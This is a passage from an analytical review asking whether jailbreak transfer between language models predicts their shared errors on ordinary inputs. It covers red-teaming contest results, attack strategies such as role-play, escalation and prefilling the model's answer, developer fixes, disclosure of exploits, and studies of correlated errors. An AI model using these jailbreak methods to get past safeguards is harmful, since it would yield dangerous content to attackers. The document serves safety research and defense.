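Nova Lite was much easier to break than Gemini 3 Pro with fixed prompts, but much harder to break in conversation. A model's resistance to a fixed set of exploits therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to an attacker who adapts. Settings also affect resistance. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a request before answering, halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

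The conversations used five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Each strategy's average success rate across the 15 models was between 20% and 30%, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80–89 percentage points. Conley and Chang conclude that strategies differ mainly in which models they separate, and less in how well they work overall. But two strategies with the same average could succeed against entirely different models, and the gap within a strategy depends only on the two most extreme models. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five strategies.

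Newer tests also find large differences between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, also a security company, lists results for 24 models from a red-teaming contest in November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants in such contests can adapt an attack to one model or reuse it from another, so these rates reflect both susceptibility to a method and transfer of specific exploits.

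The evidence is clearer that one method works on models from two developers. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that writing the opening of the model's answer for it raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. The same kind of attack had worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro 99.6% of the time. These results don't establish exploit transfer, which would require the same opening text to work on both models.

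### Fixing an exploit and fixing a weakness

The narrowest fix is to block the exact text of a known attack. Timm and colleagues expected developers to do this with widely shared jailbreaks, so they wrote new versions based on the ideas behind public attacks. The DeepSeek result shows that some developers don't even block the exact text. Reusing the old jailbreak took an attacker about 15 minutes, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for the two attacks that Struppek and colleagues developed themselves.

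Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. They dispute Google's statement that such problems need long-term work across disciplines.

A fix may also increase the effort an attack requires. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though these models remained susceptible.

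Grok's developer seems to have made a broad fix in biology. Of the 500 expert attacks, ten were universal jailbreaks in that domain for the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested the two versions only about two weeks apart, so the developer is unlikely to have trained Grok 4.5 on those exact attacks. In the other four domains, the attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

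When exploits transfer, a fix by one developer leaves the others exposed until they learn of the exploit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of chemical and biological jailbreaks, but under confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow researchers to warn other companies. Other developers may have no working channel for such reports. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to Grok's developer in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would alert all affected developers at once and give them time to fix the problem before anything became public.

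If exploits transfer between models, the clearinghouse should send the attack itself so that each developer can test and block it. If only the method works on every model, the finished attack is of little use to other developers, and the clearinghouse should tell them how the researcher made it so they can run the method on their own models.

### What to report about two models

Researchers comparing two models should report how often finished attacks transfer in each direction, and how often the method succeeds when they run it afresh on each model with the same number of queries, the same access and the same amount of expert time. If the method finds no successful attack on one model, they should report how much effort went into the search, because a failure after ten queries is much weaker evidence that the model resists the method than a failure after 10,000.

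After a fix, the experimenter should repeat both measurements, using some attacks the developer has never seen. In this invented example, model B's developer trains it to refuse 100 published attacks on model A.

| Test on model B | Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 published attacks made on A | 40 | 0 |
| 100 unpublished attacks made on A by the same method | 40 | 28 |
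| New attacks found by spending $1,000 on B | 20 | 17 |

The unpublished attacks show that most of the exploit transfer remains, and the last row shows that the method works almost as well on B as before. The published attacks alone would suggest that B no longer shares any weakness with A. The experimenter should also try attacks made on B against A, since a fix to B may change which attacks the method finds on B.

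Ratings of individual jailbreaks can't replace these measurements. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale proposed by the industry group Frontier Model Forum that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. An attacker whose top-graded jailbreak is blocked may still be able to make another one just as bad for the same price.

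The tests should also include harmless requests, because a model can resist any attack by refusing everything. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open models without separate safety filters. An attacker could realistically face either condition, but a difference between an open and a closed model may then come from the filters rather than the models.

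## Whether transfer predicts shared errors on ordinary inputs

Two models can also make the same mistake without being attacked. This often happens after a natural distribution shift, a change in ordinary inputs between training and use, such as photographs from a different camera or questions about another country's law. If transfer predicted these shared errors, developers could test how well attacks transfer between two models to learn how far to trust one to check the other.

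No published study appears to have measured both transfer and joint errors under natural shift on the same pairs of models. Hwang and colleagues came closest. They found a correlation of −0.32 between their transfer score and the benefit of combining two networks, so the score accounts for about a tenth of the variance in that benefit. But their test photographs came from the same collection as the training data, and the benefit of combining networks measures joint errors only indirectly. The other evidence covers either attacks or ordinary errors, but not both for the same pairs.

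### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected attacks to mistakes on randomly altered images. They added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by a random amount of typical size σ. Suppose a model gets a share μ of the noisy versions of an image wrong. If its decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

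d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, away. A model that fails on one in a hundred of these distant random changes therefore has an error more than 20 times closer, which an attacker can find.

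Real networks' boundaries are not flat, but the formula held approximately for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that Ford and colleagues tested. They also applied a theorem showing that, whatever the boundary's shape, at least half of the noisy images must lie within the same distance d of an error.

Ford and colleagues considered one model at a time, but the flat-boundary picture also applies to pairs of models. Noise changes each model's score by a random amount, and the correlation between the two changes is the cosine between the models' gradients. The same cosine determines how well an attack on one model works on the other. The table assumes that each model misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image.

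| Cosine between gradients | Joint errors per 10,000 noisy images | Length of attack on the first model needed to fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No length is enough |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 20 times the length that fools the first |
| 0.5 | 13 | Twice that length |
| 1 | 100 | The same length |

Under these assumptions, model pairs with more transfer also make more joint errors. But ordinary image classifiers usually have gradient cosines near zero, where the calculation predicts hardly more joint errors than chance. If such classifiers still make joint errors often, gradient alignment probably isn't the main reason.

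Random noise is also an imperfect substitute for natural changes in images. Ford and colleagues tested hardened networks on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, including blur, fog and changes in contrast. Adversarial training improved average accuracy and helped most against noise and blur. But under the most severe change in contrast, the hardened CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

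### Shared features

Non-robust features are another possible cause of both kinds of failure. If two models rely on the same faint texture, an attacker can reverse it, and a new camera might blur it away. Standard JPEG compression also alters fine detail, though it isn't designed to cause errors. Ford and colleagues found that it cut one ImageNet network's accuracy on very noisy images from 57% to 10%, although people could hardly see the difference.

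The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also links ordinary behavior to attacks, since it guarantees shared perturbations for any two classifiers that rarely disagree. But it is little help in predicting joint errors, because the guarantee depends almost entirely on accuracy. For the two classifiers in the earlier example, the guarantee would rise only from about 95% of images if they never erred together to about 99% if they made exactly the same errors.

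### Robustness to attacks and to natural shifts

The best evidence against a link comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

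Models that were more accurate on the original test set were also more accurate on the new ones, so Taori and colleagues measured robustness relative to what a model's accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the original set

If models with 80% accuracy on the original set usually reach 70% on the shifted one, one that reaches 72% has an effective robustness of two percentage points. Without this adjustment, any improvement in general accuracy would look like robustness.

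Taori and colleagues calculated the same quantity for adversarial attacks. Across models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to attacks had a −0.05 correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur had a slightly higher correlation, 0.24.

The relationship was stronger for some other shifts. In two video tests, a model had to classify the worst of several neighboring frames correctly, which is somewhat similar to facing a weak attack. Hardened models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than their accuracy predicted. But hardened ResNet-50s still did worse on average than unhardened ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points, because hardening had lowered their overall accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one hardened model did 22.7 points better than predicted.

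Hardening can even make a model more fragile under some natural shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without being part of what defines it. Grass behind a cow is an example. They proved, for a simple linear model, that an attack with budget ε can shift the prediction by

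ε · ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights, measured in a way that depends on the type of budget.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. If the attacker's budget limits the total length of the change, the most the attacker can shift the output is proportional to √(1² + 0²) = 1 in the first case and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 in the second, so using the spurious feature makes the model harder to attack. If the budget instead limits the change to each feature separately, the maximum shift is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases. The spurious feature then helps only if it varies more than the core feature, so that the budget is small by comparison.

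Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 hardened models on five image benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, especially when training had limited the total length of the adversarial change to an image. Two such models could resist nearly every attack and still both misclassify objects in unusual settings, such as cows on a beach.

Both studies measure how robust each model is, not whether two models fail on the same inputs. If two models are each wrong on 30% of shifted photographs, they might both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 30% of them, with 9% expected if their errors are independent. A near-zero correlation between two kinds of robustness doesn't show where a pair falls in that range, or whether pairs that share more attacks also share more errors.

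One of Taori and colleagues' test sets, ImageNet-A, does contain evidence about overlap. It consists of photographs from the web that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 did about as badly as guessing on these photographs, so they shared almost all of its errors on them. More accurate models gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. The photographs may just be hard for any network below a certain accuracy, and the same problem makes raw jailbreak transfer difficult to interpret.

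### Two measures of joint errors

*Beyond accuracy* measures error consistency by applying Cohen's kappa to whether two models answer each input correctly. The value is above 0 if the models are wrong on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Error agreement is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the invented example below, four models each answer 80% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Each question has three wrong options.

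| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error consistency | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 120 | 72 | 0.5 | 60% |
| A and C | 40 | 24 | 0 | 60% |
| A and D | 120 | 40 | 0.5 | 33% |

If A and B made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). The observed figure is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Neither measure is enough alone. A and C have the same error agreement as A and B but make only a third as many identical mistakes, because they are rarely wrong together. A and D are wrong together as often as A and B but usually pick different answers, so comparing their answers would reveal most of those mistakes. The third column shows how many mistakes this comparison would miss.

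*Beyond accuracy* applied error consistency to 16 convolutional networks, using photographs turned into line drawings, silhouettes or images with one object's shape and another's texture. These changes were artificial but were not designed to fool a particular network. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Pairs from the same family had a higher average kappa, but the difference was small compared with the overall level of consistency.

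Images that are hard for people and networks alike can't explain all of this. On the images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, kappa was 0.711 between a ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system, 0.331 between pairs of people, and 0.068 between people and the ResNet-50. The networks struggled with different images than people did, perhaps because they relied more on texture. This is evidence that the networks share a weakness that appears even without an attacker. Low attack transfer between architectures, such as the average of about 15% among Hwang and colleagues' networks, therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors on ordinary inputs are separate.

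### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of error agreement. It uses answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
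| Average error agreement | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if models came from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if models had the same base architecture | Not available | 7.6 points |

On Helm, error agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, six times the effect of sharing a company. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points, while sharing both a company and an architecture added about 14. Common origin may therefore matter a good deal when researchers can identify it.

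Company names are a poor guide to whether models share an origin. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the models were related. If they do share an origin, the analysis counted closely related models as coming from separate companies, which would make the company effect look smaller than it is.

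Random choice is also too low a baseline when one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose 70% of models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two. Two such models that choose independently will agree about 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), compared with 33% if they chose at random. Tempting wrong options could account for much of Helm's 60%. More accurate models may also agree more because the few questions they miss are more likely to have such an option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and some questions are harder, and they call for a measure that allows for both.

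Wrong answer keys add to the problem. If 3% of the keys are wrong and a model always gives the true answer to those questions, those questions make up 3 of every 10 recorded errors for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 3 of every 40 for one with 60%. Two highly accurate models would therefore seem to share many errors on questions they had both answered correctly.

Shared errors can still have serious effects, whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it made the same mistake. In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants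 may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily an error.

Two studies from 2026 found high agreement between models from different companies, but neither changes the overall conclusion much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
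|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to avoid option D, but not for tempting wrong answers. The result for Opus was not statistically significant, and all three results are based on few questions. Each model usually repeated its wrong answer when asked again, so the shared mistakes were not random slips. Ding notes that some of the answer keys may be wrong, and all four models missed six of the 46 questions.

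*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which is an average over pairs of models. For example, if four of five failing models choose the same wrong option, 80% of them have made the most common mistake, but only six of the ten pairs agree.

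A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right on about 98%, so the errors overlapped. But some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models weren't given or on a very recent court ruling. Any model would probably fail on those, regardless of how it had learned the law.

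Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the groups reflected the models' ability more than which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about errors, because the comparison included correct answers. Opus and Gemini were so accurate that they would have agreed on at least 77% of the questions even if they never made the same mistake.

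### Different causes

For language models, error agreement seems to depend heavily on accuracy, at least on Helm, while jailbreak transfer seems to depend more on safety training and possibly on the developer. Attacks transferred well between models from the same company in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, and Meade and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimization resisted nearly all optimized suffixes. *SoK* similarly concludes that weaker models without comparable safeguards are at greater risk of transfer when attackers have access to advanced models. But none of these comparisons fully corrects for how easily each target fails.

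Chang and colleagues found that pretraining affected how often their models broke more than the order of the safety-training examples did. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation, differences between pretraining runs on the same data explained 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples explained 19%. Which jailbreaks worked also depended heavily on the pretraining run. The researchers could identify a model's run among 75 candidates 98% of the time from its results on 50 random prompts, even after they repeated the safety training in a different order. The models they compared always had the same safety-training data, so the study didn't test how much a different kind of safety training would matter.

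Ordinary errors may follow a different pattern from jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which repeating the pretraining changed answers on ordinary tasks less than repeating the fine-tuning did. They found the reverse for jailbreaks. The contrast is only suggestive, because BERT is a very different kind of model and its fine-tuning teaches it the task itself.

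If accuracy and safety training have these separate effects, a simple comparison of transfer with error agreement could be misleading. Suppose pairs of recent models share, on average, 70% of their wrong answers and 5% of attacks, while pairs of older models share 45% of their wrong answers and 40% of attacks. Across all pairs, more transfer would go with less error agreement. Yet within each group, the pairs that shared more attacks might also share more errors.

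### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would measure transfer and joint errors on the same pairs of models, using perhaps 40 models from at least eight families. The models should vary in accuracy within each family so that the analysis can separate the effect of accuracy from that of family.

The experimenters would try every attack on every model the same number of times and keep the failed attacks in the data. For each pair of models, they would calculate an odds ratio within each request or image class, using attacks made against models outside the pair. They would also need to correct for random variation in the models' answers, as Chang and colleagues did.

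They would then measure joint errors on several natural shifts. For image models, these could include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, but not ImageNet-A, because its images were chosen using one network's mistakes. For language models, they could include questions about recent events, less common languages and unfamiliar legal systems, with expert-checked answer keys. The tests need to be large, because two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be wrong on only about ten of 1,000 questions. The baseline for error agreement should come from the wrong answers of models outside the pair, so that wrong answers that are common across models don't count as a shared weakness.

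For each shift, the experimenters could fit

Eᵢⱼ = b · Tᵢⱼ + c · (aᵢ · aⱼ) + d · Fᵢⱼ + uᵢ + uⱼ + error

where Eᵢⱼ is the joint-error score for models i and j, Tᵢⱼ their corrected transfer and aᵢ and aⱼ their accuracies on unshifted inputs. Fᵢⱼ is 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The terms uᵢ and uⱼ absorb anything that raises one model's scores with all its partners, including its own accuracy. If b is positive, pairs with more transfer make more joint errors than their accuracy, family and individual tendencies would predict.

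An ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence because each of the forty models appears in 39 of the 780 pairs, so one unusual model can affect 39 results. A better test shuffles the models' names in the transfer table, moving each model's row and column together, and fits the equation again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large b becomes when the transfer scores are assigned to the wrong models. Shuffling names only within families would preserve the similarities between models in the same family.

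Transfer might not be useful even if b is clearly positive, because developers can already measure how often two models err together on ordinary test questions, which takes less work than attacking them. The experimenters should therefore hold out whole model families, predict those families' joint errors under each shift, and check whether adding transfer improves on predictions made from accuracy and unshifted joint errors alone.

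Researchers could begin with existing data. Taori and colleagues released their testbed of 204 image models, which already covers the natural shifts, so researchers would mainly need to try attacks across those models. Chang and colleagues released their safety-trained language models with the jailbreak results for each prompt. Asking these models ordinary questions would show whether two copies of one pretraining run also share more everyday mistakes than two separate runs on the same data. The models are small, so the questions would have to be easy enough for them to get some right.
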